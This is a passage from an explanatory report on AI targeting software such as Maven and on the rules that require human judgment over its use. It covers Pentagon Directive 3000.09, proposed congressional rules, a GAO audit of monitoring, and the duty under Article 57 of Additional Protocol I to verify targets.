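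Evidence that such systems protect civilians is harder to find. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the system was introduced. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. Other changes in the campaign may explain the increase, but the finding still counts against assuming that better data will mean fewer civilian deaths. An army that saves a minute on each target can use it to examine that target more closely or to move on to another, and commanders who count strikes will be inclined to move on.

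### What American policy requires

The main American rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The version of 25 January 2023, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. According to a Department of Defense summary, operators must use the weapons "with appropriate care".

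The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover it, although it could cover similar software inside a missile or its launcher. This is rather odd, because the directive requires room for human judgment in a missile that picks its own target but not in a program that recommends targets to a person firing an ordinary missile.

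The 2023 text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise it, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed one. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

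The revised targeting doctrine calls for caution about over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates an action and a person only monitors it. At present, an operator in doubt can hold off a strike by waiting, because nothing happens until he approves it. In the future systems, he would have to step in to stop it.

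A defence bill in Congress would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The ban would cover decision-support systems, but the bill does not define the judgment it requires. A Senate panel has approved more specific rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, they would require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to record the data and logic used to select targets. An officer who held fire could use such records to defend that decision.

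Other governments use different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "meaningful human control" for a group of 42 states, but none of these phrases specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without such monitoring, operators cannot learn how often a system errs in present conditions. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three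 of its ten posts.

### The duty to verify, and the operator who says no

The laws of war apply to an attack regardless of what software helped plan it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and an attack must be called off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these duties as binding on all states under customary law.

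"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances. An officer reviewing a house that will still be there the next day can do much more than a missile crew with one minute, so the law expects more of him, or of the commander who decides on the strike. An army that sets a 20-second limit for its own convenience can hardly claim that nothing more was feasible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. Since 2019, it has also argued that software that only advises should support human judgment and not replace it, because the legal duties rest on people. *Gaza*, a Human Rights Watch news release, similarly opposes any targeting decision based solely on a machine's recommendation.

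None of these rules appears to protect an operator who rejects an output and turns out to be wrong. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to leave room for the operator's judgment, but its published requirements do not address whether his superiors may punish him for exercising it. A soldier's duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders helps him if the target is plainly a school, but not if he only suspects that a man on the list is carrying somebody else's phone.

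The duty to verify targets under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I may help an operator more than disputing the system's output, because he does not need evidence that the output is false. He can say that nobody had checked the target, although there was time to do so and the law required it. His commander may still take him off the job for approving too few targets.
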